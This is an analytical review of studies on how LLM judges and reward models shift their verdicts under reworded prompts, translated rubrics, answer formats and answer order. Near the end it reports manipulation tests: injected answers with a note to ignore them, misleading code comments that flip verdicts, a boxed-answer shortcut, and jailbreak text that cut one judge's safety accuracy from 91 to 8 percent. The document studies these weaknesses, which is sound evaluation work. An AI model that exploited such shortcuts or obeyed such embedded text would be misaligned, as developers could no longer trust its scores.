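"Greatest" and "best" produced very similar scores, as paraphrases should. "Worst" did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored low under both "best" and "worst", and a few scored high under both, including "depends" and "impossible".

The two questions have different correct answers, so the scores have to change, but they need not be mirror images. For example, a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to both questions, and "depends" is a passable answer to both. The result is therefore not a failure of invariance. Asking a judge which of two answers is worse is different, because the question and the answers stay the same.

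The experiment does offer some evidence that factors unrelated to the question influence the scores. After adjusting for how positive or negative a word is, Christian and colleagues found that more common words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models for "worst", but in only two for "best" and five for "greatest". Common words may be better answers to some questions, but there is no obvious reason they would be better answers to a question about the worst thing ever.

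They also found that the scores for "best" separated positive words from one another more sharply than they separated negative words. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, although only half the models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking human raters which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. Their experiment didn't vary the question put to raters, so this remains a hypothesis.

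### How much of the sensitivity is an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive language models are to prompts, because rigid scoring marks correct answers as wrong when they arrive in an unexpected form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first used a standard scoring method that takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge instead compared the model's written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

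This finding concerns the prompts given to the models that answer the questions. The judge's own instruction stayed the same within each benchmark, and the judge could see the correct answer. The study shows that a judge can recognize the same answer in different forms, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdict would stay the same if its own instruction changed.

Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Correctness was the same under every prompt for 73 percent of the questions, but for only 52 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Gains and losses on the other questions largely cancelled out in the average.

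Their warning about rigid scoring does apply to studies of judges. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed replies. Its excess flip rate was 7.6 points when the researchers excluded those replies and 26.6 points when they counted each one as a flip. *JudgeSense* counts a malformed reply as a disagreement. Subtracting the rerun rate removes part of the effect, since malformed replies also lower a judge's agreement with itself. The rest remains if one wording causes more formatting errors than the other.

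The main findings don't depend on this artefact. Apart from Gemini, the small judges in the study by Weng and colleagues returned a readable verdict on every rewrite, and Haiku and DeepSeek still had significant excess flips. In *JudgeSense*, almost no coherence replies were malformed, and coherence had by far the largest excess.

### Locking the rubric

Developers can also keep the wording constant. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that uses a language model to turn a rubric into a checklist, with rules for what counts as evidence. The system stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that would reveal any later change, and uses the same checklist for every text. For each item, the judge decides whether the feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence that the software can check against the text.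 A final step uses 200 texts with human scores to convert the results to the human scale.

To test stability, Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the rubric's criteria and, separately, paraphrased the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they report that their system's agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable, while methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric tended to shift more. But two versions of a rubric can agree equally well with human scores and still give the same text different scores, as the five prompts in the study by Subasic and colleagues did.

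Locking may not account for most of the stability. Hong and colleagues note that another method that adjusts scores afterwards was also fairly stable, and the conversion to the human scale can correct a judge that has become uniformly harsher. When they removed locking but kept the other steps, agreement with human scores on a set of student essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68 (standard error 0.05 for the lower figure), a difference that could easily be chance. On a set of texts generated from structured data, agreement fell further, from 0.61 to 0.55. Neither comparison tested whether locking made scores more stable when the rubric changed.

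Locking guarantees that every text is scored against the same checklist, which removes one source of unfairness, but it doesn't make the checklist right. The model that writes the checklist may produce a different one on another run or from a paraphrased rubric, and locking would preserve either version. Before locking, a developer could generate checklists from several paraphrases, score the same texts with each, and look at the texts whose scores differ.

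## Changing the language

Suppose the law firm opens an office in Seoul. It can translate the instruction to the judge, the client's question, and the letter that answers it. Translating the instruction alone changes only the framing, because the judge still reads the same letter. Translating the letter produces a new text, and its score should match the old one only if the translation kept the letter's quality. If an experiment translates all three at once, we can't tell which translation changed a verdict.

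In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied the languages of the question, the answer and the judging instruction separately. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in six languages, and each model then judged whether its own answer was true. The answer stayed fixed while the judging instruction appeared in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The score was the probability of "True" versus "False", much like the Yes/No reward that Wang and colleagues use. One correct French answer scored 1.00 under English or French instructions and below 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones, a difference of more than 12 points in log-odds.

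Putting the instruction in another language is an extreme case of reframing. On average, it changed the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by at most 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It changed the typical gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 0.04. Every version of the instruction kept the English words "True" and "False", which may explain part of the effect.

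### Three causes with one symptom

If the firm translates its rubric and letters into Korean and the judge starts failing letters that passed in English, the translation may be wrong. Or the translation may be as good as possible, but "polite" sets a different standard because Korean verb endings mark respect in a way that English ones don't. Or the judge may read Korean badly. The firm sees the same changed verdicts in all three cases, but only the last is the judge's mistake.

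Translation errors are common even in professional work. Yeom and colleagues audited MMMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test translated by professional translators, and found major defects in 38 of 144 items. In 23 of those, the answer options no longer matched the original, with some fractions turned into dates.

Other items have no faithful translation. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated the RewardBench test but removed requests such as finding two rhymes for "moon" or correcting the commas in an English sentence. Rubrics have the same problem. Hisada and colleagues, cited in *Judging the Judges* (2026), found that English rubrics can penalise appropriate Japanese answers and that many criteria need adapting for Japan.

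The usual check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the Korean rubric back into English and someone compares the result with the original. This catches errors such as a dropped "not", but it doesn't catch a change of norms, since "polite" comes back as "polite" even if the two languages have different standards of politeness. A skilled translator may also restore a meaning that was missing from the Korean, which hides the error.

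Changing one element at a time, as Yeom and colleagues did, shows which element changes a verdict but not why. Bilingual raters can help explain why. If the firm's bilingual lawyers apply both rubrics to the same letters and change their verdicts about as often as the judge does, the two rubrics probably require different things. If only the judge's verdicts change, the judge is at fault. The lawyers can also try to repair the Korean wording, and if no rewording removes the difference, it is likely to be a difference in norms.

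Researchers seldom do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. It found that most relied on a single judge and that adequate human checks were often missing for the languages with little training data.

### Agreement with English

Gureja and colleagues made the first broad measurements of reward models across languages. They translated 2,869 pairs of answers into each of 23 languages with Google Translate and tested about two dozen models. The prompted models read an English instruction that named the languages involved, so only the questions and answers changed language. Compared with English, accuracy fell by 3 percent on average for the prompted models and by more than 8 percent for models that take no written instruction.

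They also compared each model's choices in English with its choices on the same pairs in the other languages. No model's choices matched completely. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate across the 23 languages than Llama 3 70B (76.6 against 71.8 percent) but less consistent with its English choices. Most of the differences were in general chat, with fewer on safety and reasoning questions, which have more definite answers.

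Translation quality explains part of the gap. Accuracy was 1 to 3 percent higher with Google Translate than with a weaker system. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish at first agreed with the original labels on only 80 to 87 percent of a sample. Agreement rose to 94 to 98 percent after filtering and correction, but by then the researchers had discussed the disagreements with the annotators and updated some labels, so the higher figure is not an independent check.

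Newer models are more accurate. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 90.8 percent on the same test for the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 83.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study.

The most cited figure for judges comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025). They gave five judges parallel material in 25 languages, covering five tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and measured agreement between languages by treating each one as a separate rater. They put the average Fleiss' kappa at about 0.3, but their printed results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

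These low figures are weaker evidence of instability than they seem. Every answer in the experiment was the reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and when nearly all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is already high, so kappa can be low even if the verdicts rarely differ. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the answers on one reading-comprehension set, so two of its verdicts drawn at random would match about 95 percent of the time. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries, where it accepted 65.6 percent of the answers. That kappa implies that its verdicts matched only 79 percent of the time, so they differed about five times as often as GPT-3.5's.

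Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, encountered the same problem with reference answers and call the near-zero kappas an artefact. Even so, 21 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries were mismatched, which is still a lot.

A test made up of correct answers also can't expose a judge that accepts wrong ones. Yeom and colleagues found this fault in M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual evaluation, when they used it to mark the multiple-choice answers. The ten models scored 19.8 percentage points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones when their chosen options were checked against the answer key, but only 3.8 points higher when the judge marked them. In a sample that people also marked, the judge passed 66 percent of the answers and the people passed 38 percent. Defects in the Hindi questions probably inflate the 19.8-point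 gap, but a developer who trusted the judge would have seen little difference between the languages.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Even a judge with the same accuracy in two languages may prefer different answers in them. Suppose it chooses correctly on 80 of 100 pairs in English and on 80 in Korean. The number of changed choices is

errors in English + errors in Korean − 2 × errors in both.

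A reward model that gets 20 of 100 pairs wrong in each of two languages is 80% accurate in both, but the number of choices that change between languages depends on how the errors overlap. No choices change if the errors fall on the same pairs, about 32 change if the errors are unrelated, and 40 change if they never coincide.

Real results also show that a judge can be more consistent across languages on a task where it is less accurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge was right 74 percent of the time on a set of story endings, with a kappa of 0.24 across languages. On a set of harder exam questions, it was right only 56 percent of the time, but it more often made the same mistakes across languages, with a kappa of 0.55.

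Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, directly measured how often judges' choices changed with the language. The study used LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. A language model translated every item into Chinese and into a mix of Chinese and English. It was instructed to preserve every mistake, since correcting the worse answer would spoil the test. Four judges saw each version with the answers in both orders. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of the choices differed from those made in English.

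Yin doesn't report how often the choices change when the same prompt is run twice, so some of these changes may be noise. The accuracy figures help set a minimum for the changes that aren't noise, because a rerun should turn right choices wrong about as often as it turns wrong choices right. The table gives percentages for English and Chinese, with the last two columns calculated from Yin's accuracy and flip figures. Ties count as wrong.

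| Judge | Right in English | Right in Chinese | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9 | 71.7 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5 | 86.5 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

Noise can't explain the 3-to-6-point surplus of losses over gains, but it could explain most of the other changes. The surplus may come from translation errors rather than the judges, because no bilingual person checked the translations. An automatic check, which covered only empty fields, missing text and altered numbers, flagged 19 items. With those items dropped, between 9.1 and 13.8 percent of choices still changed. Yin kept all the other items, including any that depend on English spelling or grammar.

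A bias toward English couldn't have caused the changed choices, since both answers in those comparisons were in the same language. Yin tested for this bias by pairing the better answer with its own Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. The judges called a tie in 82 to 98 percent of cases, and in the rest, all four chose the Chinese text more often. A bias toward English would matter to a developer who compares English answers with Chinese ones.

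### The same rule in Korean and English

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, translated the rubric and kept the answers fixed. Their twelve criteria describe how a helper should behave in a support conversation, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. They wrote each criterion in Korean and English as a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a requirement under a condition, and a requirement followed by an exception. The conditional and exception versions also mean the same as each other.

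Six inexpensive models from three companies judged 60 conversations and 144 short cases built to lie near the boundary of a rule. Judges from different companies agreed less under the Korean rubric (a kappa of 0.687) than under the English one (0.745), although the conversations were in Korean. On the boundary cases the gap depended heavily on grammar:

| Form of the criterion | Korean rubric | English rubric |
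|---|---|---|
| Plain requirement | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| With an exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

These figures compare different judges. A single judge also changed its verdict between the Korean and English versions of the same criterion in 10.8 percent of cases for plain requirements and 15 to 16 percent for the other forms.

One criterion required that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a conversation that ended with a summary. With both English versions and the plain Korean one, its verdict was that the counselor had met the requirement. With the negated Korean version, its verdict was "violated", and the reason it gave was that the counselor had summarised. The model identified the summary correctly but applied the rule backwards, which a difference in norms between Korean and English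 speakers would not explain.

The large drops under negation came from five of the twelve criteria. For the other seven, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. Some of the Korean sentences may just be awkward. Claude wrote all the criteria and compared the back-translations, and no person reviewed them before the experiment. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when one model certified another's edits. The result doesn't depend on the two Claude judges, since the gap between the languages was wider without them.

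Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model run with reasoning switched on, changed its verdict on the boundary cases between the plain and negated versions only 3.5 percent of the time in Korean and never in English. Across both pairs of equivalent versions combined, GPT-5.4 nano changed its verdict 24.3 percent of the time in Korean and 9.7 percent in English. Han and Kim had also expected worked examples to narrow the language gap, but the examples left it unchanged.

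### Whether to translate the rubric

A developer whose users write in Hindi can translate the judge's instruction into Hindi or leave it in English. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers English, Spanish and Basque, found English instructions sufficient and often better than translated ones.

Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, got a different result in Hindi. Their judges checked whether software written by AI agents met a list of requirements. GPT-4o marked 42.8 percent of the requirements as met when both the requirements and the instruction were in Hindi, but 23.2 percent when the instruction was in English. The software was the same, so at least one of these rates is badly wrong. In Arabic, changing the instruction to English made almost no difference (23.7 and 24.1 percent).

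The ranking of the judges also changed with the language. In English, GPT-4o passed 44.7 percent of requirements and Gemini 3 Flash passed 35.2 percent, but in Arabic Gemini passed 51.7 percent and GPT-4o only 26.2 percent. The paper describes the judge with the highest pass rate as the strongest, but a higher rate shows only that a judge is more lenient, not that it is more accurate. The same caution applies to an exploratory check in *Judging the Judges*, where translating a health rubric into Spanish raised the average grade of Spanish answers. The grades under the English rubric may have been too low, or those under the Spanish one too high.

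Mehrabi and colleagues tested the choice on a much larger scale. They used four open models as judges to score material in 27 languages, 18 of them African languages with few digital resources, under nine prompting strategies. These included asking for step-by-step reasoning, assigning the judge a role, and translating the whole instruction into the language of the answer. Across more than a million scores, the choice of judge accounted for 8.7 percent of the variance and the strategy for 1.2 percent. The interaction between the two accounted for another 5.6 percent, meaning that a strategy that raised one judge's scores lowered another's.

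Translating the instruction raised the average score given by one judge, Gemma 3, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It lowered the average given by another, Aya Expanse, by 0.32 points, with a drop of 2.16 in Yoruba. Gemma's rise may have little to do with language, because the comparison was with a basic English prompt under which it gave unusually low scores, and its scores recovered under the other strategies too. Poor translation may have caused Aya's drop, since native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages.

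A comparison with human ratings avoids Gemma's odd baseline. On machine translations involving African languages, the scores correlated with people's ratings as follows:

| Judge | English instruction | Translated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Translation helped three judges slightly and hurt Aya, a model built for multilingual use. A developer can't tell from studies of other judges whether translation will help their own, and a change in the average score doesn't show which version works better.

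### Construct or competence

If a judge's only problem is that it reads a language less well, its accuracy should be lower in that language, especially where the grammar is difficult, and stronger models should do better. The experiments with Chinese items and Korean rubrics fit this pattern fairly well, although faulty translations could produce some of it too. If a translated rubric measured a different construct, scores might still be perfectly consistent within each language, but skilled bilingual readers would also change their verdicts between versions. None of these studies had bilingual people apply both versions of a rubric to the same answers.

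Most of the tasks were also unlikely to reveal a difference in norms, because whether a response names the right option or follows an instruction doesn't depend on whether the language is Hindi or English. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about competence but very little about criteria such as politeness or tone, where translation is most likely to change the construct.

Poor reading can also change what a judge measures. On the causal account of validity, a score measures clarity only if clarity affects it. A judge that can't follow a text still has to return a score, so something other than clarity will determine it. Yin looked through a sample of the changed choices and thought, without counting cases, that some judges gave more weight to fluency after translation and checked the instruction less strictly. If that happens often, the Chinese scores partly measure a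 different attribute because the judges read Chinese poorly.

A developer who never compares scores across languages needs less than the full invariance that survey researchers debate. Zhang and colleagues took a reward model trained on English preferences and used it to score 64 answers to each prompt in seven European languages. They then trained two models to favor the best answer over a clearly worse one. This method only requires the reward model to rank answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if Danish scores are consistently lower than English ones. The larger trained model, with 9 billion parameters, beat its original version in all seven languages, winning 54 to 58 percent of comparisons judged by another language model. Under a second judge, the larger model still won in every language, but the smaller one fell below 50 percent in Danish and English.

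## Changing the input and the answer format

The law firm could have its judge score each letter from 1 to 7, or show it two drafts and ask which is better. If both formats measure clarity, the draft with the higher score should usually win the comparison too. Experiments suggest that it often doesn't, and that irrelevant features affect pairwise verdicts more than they affect scores.

### Irrelevant features in two formats

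Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how often changing an answer's style reverses a judge's preference. They first recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. A language model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive tone, in denser academic prose, or with more flattery, and the judge assessed the pair again. The rewrites were meant to leave the content alone, and the model was told not to correct any mistakes. In the pairwise format, the judge saw the answers in both orders and the researchers combined the results. In the pointwise format, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the rewrites reversed, averaged over the three styles.

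| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9 | 32.3 |

The overall averages are about 9 percent for pointwise scores and 35 percent for pairwise choices. The larger judges did no better than the smaller ones.

These figures don't show that pointwise scores are free of the bias. Suppose an assertive tone raises the judge's estimate of an answer's quality by 0.2 points. If the judge reports whole numbers, most scores stay the same, but that small difference may decide a direct comparison of two similar answers. Tone may also be a legitimate part of quality on MT-Bench, where the questions are open-ended. Tripathi and colleagues didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many preferences change from rewording alone.

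Their other experiments are more informative because the criterion was strict. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed three formatting rules, which a program could check. When both answers followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. The prompt allowed pairwise judges to call a tie, but they did so in only 2.4 to 7.3 percent of these cases. Pointwise scores tied in 84.6 to 93.2 percent. Pointwise scoring had an advantage here because two fully compliant answers should both get the top score.

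The researchers then paired a compliant answer with one that broke one, two or three of the rules. The judges usually identified the compliant answer in both formats. When the rule-breaking answer also had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if it broke only one or two rules. Pointwise accuracy hardly changed, so the pointwise scores were still sensitive to rule-breaking but little affected by tone. This part of the study used only the two larger judges, both open models from 2024.

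### Winners among nearly equal answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions and score every answer from 1 to 10, repeating each judgment 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The figure averaged 2.9 percent on about half the questions and 23.6 percent on the rest. Some of this instability may be a reaction to the order of the answers, which varied at random between runs.

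The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points under GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 points under GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging produces winners when the judge's own scores show little evidence of a difference. However, the significance test behind this conclusion tested whether one model's answers scored higher overall across the 29 questions, so it could miss differences on individual questions that went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

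The scores contain more evidence than the test shows. Scores for the same answer varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times as large. With only one score per answer, a true gap of 0.36 and normally distributed noise, the better answer would get the higher score only 66 percent of the time. The pairwise verdicts matched the judge's usual verdict 86 percent of the time, so the pairwise format may simply be more precise for close pairs.

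### One construct or two

The simplest explanation for both studies is that the formats measure the same quality with different amounts of noise. If q_A and q_B are the average scores of answers A and B over many pointwise runs, then

P(A beats B) = σ(k(q_A − q_B)),

where k is larger when pairwise verdicts are less noisy. Whatever the value of k, the answer with the higher average score should win most of the comparisons.

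The alternative is that a comparison gives extra weight to some other feature, such as assertiveness. The model then needs another term:

P(A beats B) = σ(k(q_A − q_B) + d(f_A − f_B)),

where f is how assertive an answer is and d is the extra weight. In an invented example, A scores half a point higher than B, and k is 2. If the answers are equally assertive, A wins 73 percent of the time. If B is one unit more assertive and d is 1.5, A wins only 38 percent of the time. Noise alone could bring A's chances down toward 50 percent, but not below it.

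To estimate d, researchers would need many runs of both formats on the same pairs, in both orders, with quality and tone varied separately. The formatting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues comes close to this design. An assertive tone lowered pairwise accuracy while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that d is above zero. But accuracy can stay the same while the gap between two scores shrinks, so confirming this would require the average scores. Yagubyan's 50 runs of each format would allow a simpler check of whether the answer that usually wins the pairwise comparison also has the higher average score.

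Cycles are another possible sign of a second construct. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C on a single scale of quality. Tripathi and colleagues found violations of this rule in 7.6 percent of cases for a large Llama 3 judge and 10.8 percent for a small one. Noise could also explain these, since a judge choosing at random between the answers in each of three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Only repeated runs can show whether the same cycle recurs.

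When the researchers replaced one of three answers being ranked together, the order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17 percent of cases, most often when the replaced answer came first in the list. Reward models that score a group of answers together may have the same problem.

### The identical-pair test

A developer can test a pairwise judge by showing it the same answer twice, without knowing how good the answer is. Any verdict other than a tie is wrong. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) names the rate of such verdicts after dark current, the faint signal that a camera sensor produces in the dark.

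On ordinary text, judges rarely pick a winner between two identical answers. On 102 items from RewardBench 2, two Qwen models never did, under either a neutral prompt or one that set a stricter standard for preferring an answer. With only 102 items, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9 percent. A later run with gpt-oss-120b produced two errors under the neutral prompt and none under the strict one.

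A judge can treat blank answers differently from ordinary text. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts, but always chose a winner when both answers were empty (40 times) or contained only spaces (40 times). Pooling the three conditions gives an error rate of 67 percent, which badly misrepresents how the judge treats ordinary text. The error matters only if blank answers can reach the judge.

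Identical answers are also a much easier test than different answers of equal quality. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the number of pairs with each outcome.

| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | One win, one tie | Two ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
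| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges called every pair of identical texts a tie, but Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose by position when the wording differed. Qwen2.5 14B chose by position about half the time and consistently chose one answer in most of the remaining pairs. Some of those consistent choices may reflect differences in quality that the checklist didn't cover.

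A judge that always replies "tie" would pass the identical-pair test, so Usami and colleagues also measured how often each judge chose the better of two unequal answers. The strict prompt lowered Qwen2.5 32B's success rate on RewardBench 2 from 82.4 to 58.8 percent and raised its ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons. On the checklist pairs, a strict prompt stopped the judge from picking a winner between equal answers, but it also cut how often the judge detected a single missing requirement from 94 to 50 percent. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off between stability and sensitivity.

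On simple tasks, more recent judges can both call ties between equivalent answers and pick the better of two unequal ones. Usami and colleagues wrote short programs in sets of three: a correct version, a differently written version that gave the same output for every allowed input, and a faulty version. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super called a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs, in both orders and under both prompts. Qwen3.8 preferred the correct program to the faulty one 95 to 96 percent of the time, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time. The prompts told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency, and the programs came from only eight templates. Even so, the results show that the pairwise format does not by itself make judges reluctant to call ties.

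A judge can do well overall and still be weak in one area. In a larger test on 485 items, a Qwen3.5 judge made no errors on identical pairs and agreed with the benchmark's labels in 80 percent of comparisons under the strict prompt, but in only 38 percent on items that tested precise instruction-following. The required reply format can also disqualify a judge. Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 replies in Markdown code markers instead of returning plain JSON, a structured data format, and the researchers counted them all as invalid.

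### Repeatable but biased

The order of the two answers is part of the layout, and a judge can react to it the same way on every run. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. They showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias should choose the first answer half the time. They defined position bias as how far the judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from one half.

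Two judges were almost perfectly repeatable but had strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues had predicted that at least one judge would exceed 0.95 on reliability and 0.10 on bias.

A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability and position bias can occur together, though the researchers call the combination a paradox. The audit doesn't show that repeatable judges are generally more biased, because only two of the 16 judges with both measurements met both conditions. Across all 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. The researchers had switched off reasoning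 in several models, which may have affected those models' bias.

Average bias can also be low because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 7.7 to 25.3 percent.

Norman and colleagues also report that simple agreement with human labels on MT-Bench exceeds Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 or so that they found. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because the agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. A developer comparing published figures for pairwise judges should therefore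 check how each study treated ties.

### Surface changes and trained reward models

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not have changed which answer was better. They tested ten reward models, of which seven were of the classic kind and three were language models prompted to compare two answers. Most of the alterations changed the text being judged, and the judging prompt stayed the same, so the experiment measures stability to changes in the input rather than in the instruction.

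Of the three types of alteration, controlled ones used fixed templates, naturalistic ones imitated noise such as typing errors, and targeted ones applied to code, mathematics or safety. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after some of these alterations, for a classic reward model (Skywork-Reward 27B) and a prompted one (Skywork-Critic 70B). The starting figures vary because each alteration applies to a different part of the benchmark.

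| Type | Alteration | Classic model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Quotation marks around the texts | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Controlled | Better answer pasted above the question, with a note to ignore it | 79 → 64 | 95 → 81 |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Naturalistic | Letters replaced by neighboring keys | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Naturalistic | Letters replaced by look-alike characters | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
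| Targeted | Final answers in mathematics swap formats | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Targeted | Comment "bad" on correct code, "good" on faulty code | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

The prompted model handled typing errors well but was no better than the classic one with look-alike characters, which most readers wouldn't notice. The mathematics result suggests a shortcut. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a model that favors boxes will score well on the original test and worse once the formats are swapped. The largest drop on safety questions was for another prompted model, Self-taught-evaluator 70B, whose accuracy fell from 91 to 8 percent when the request included text designed to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules.

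Some of the lost accuracy comes from the altered inputs rather than the reward models. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. If one answer is better because of a precise phrase, a paraphrase may remove the difference. Misleading comments also make a program worse, although working code should still score higher than faulty code.

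The alterations also changed the ranking of the reward models. Of the seven classic models, the one most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the human score for answer y to question x, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, training minimises

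(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term rewards agreement with people, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. The researchers set α to 10. Suppose people scored an answer 3.0, and the model scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.8. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 1.6, so training mainly brings the two scores together. The first term is still necessary, because without it a model could avoid any penalty by giving every answer the same score.

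The table compares accuracy in percent with and without the penalty.

| Test set | Original items, standard | Original items, penalty | Altered items, standard | Altered items, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty raised accuracy on altered items by about 3 to 4 points in three of the four sets. It lowered accuracy on the original items in all four sets, and in the safety set it also lowered accuracy on altered items. Wu and colleagues emphasise that it roughly halved the accuracy lost to alterations on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items rather than higher accuracy on altered ones.

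On Chat Hard, training on paraphrases barely reduced the loss from paraphrasing, which was 6.6 points for the standard model and 6.4 for the new one. Unexpectedly, it helped much more with the other alterations, where the average loss fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points.

Each reward model selected the best of 64 answers, and Llama-3-70B judged the new reward model's selections better in up to 59 percent of comparisons. Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, and no people checked the result.

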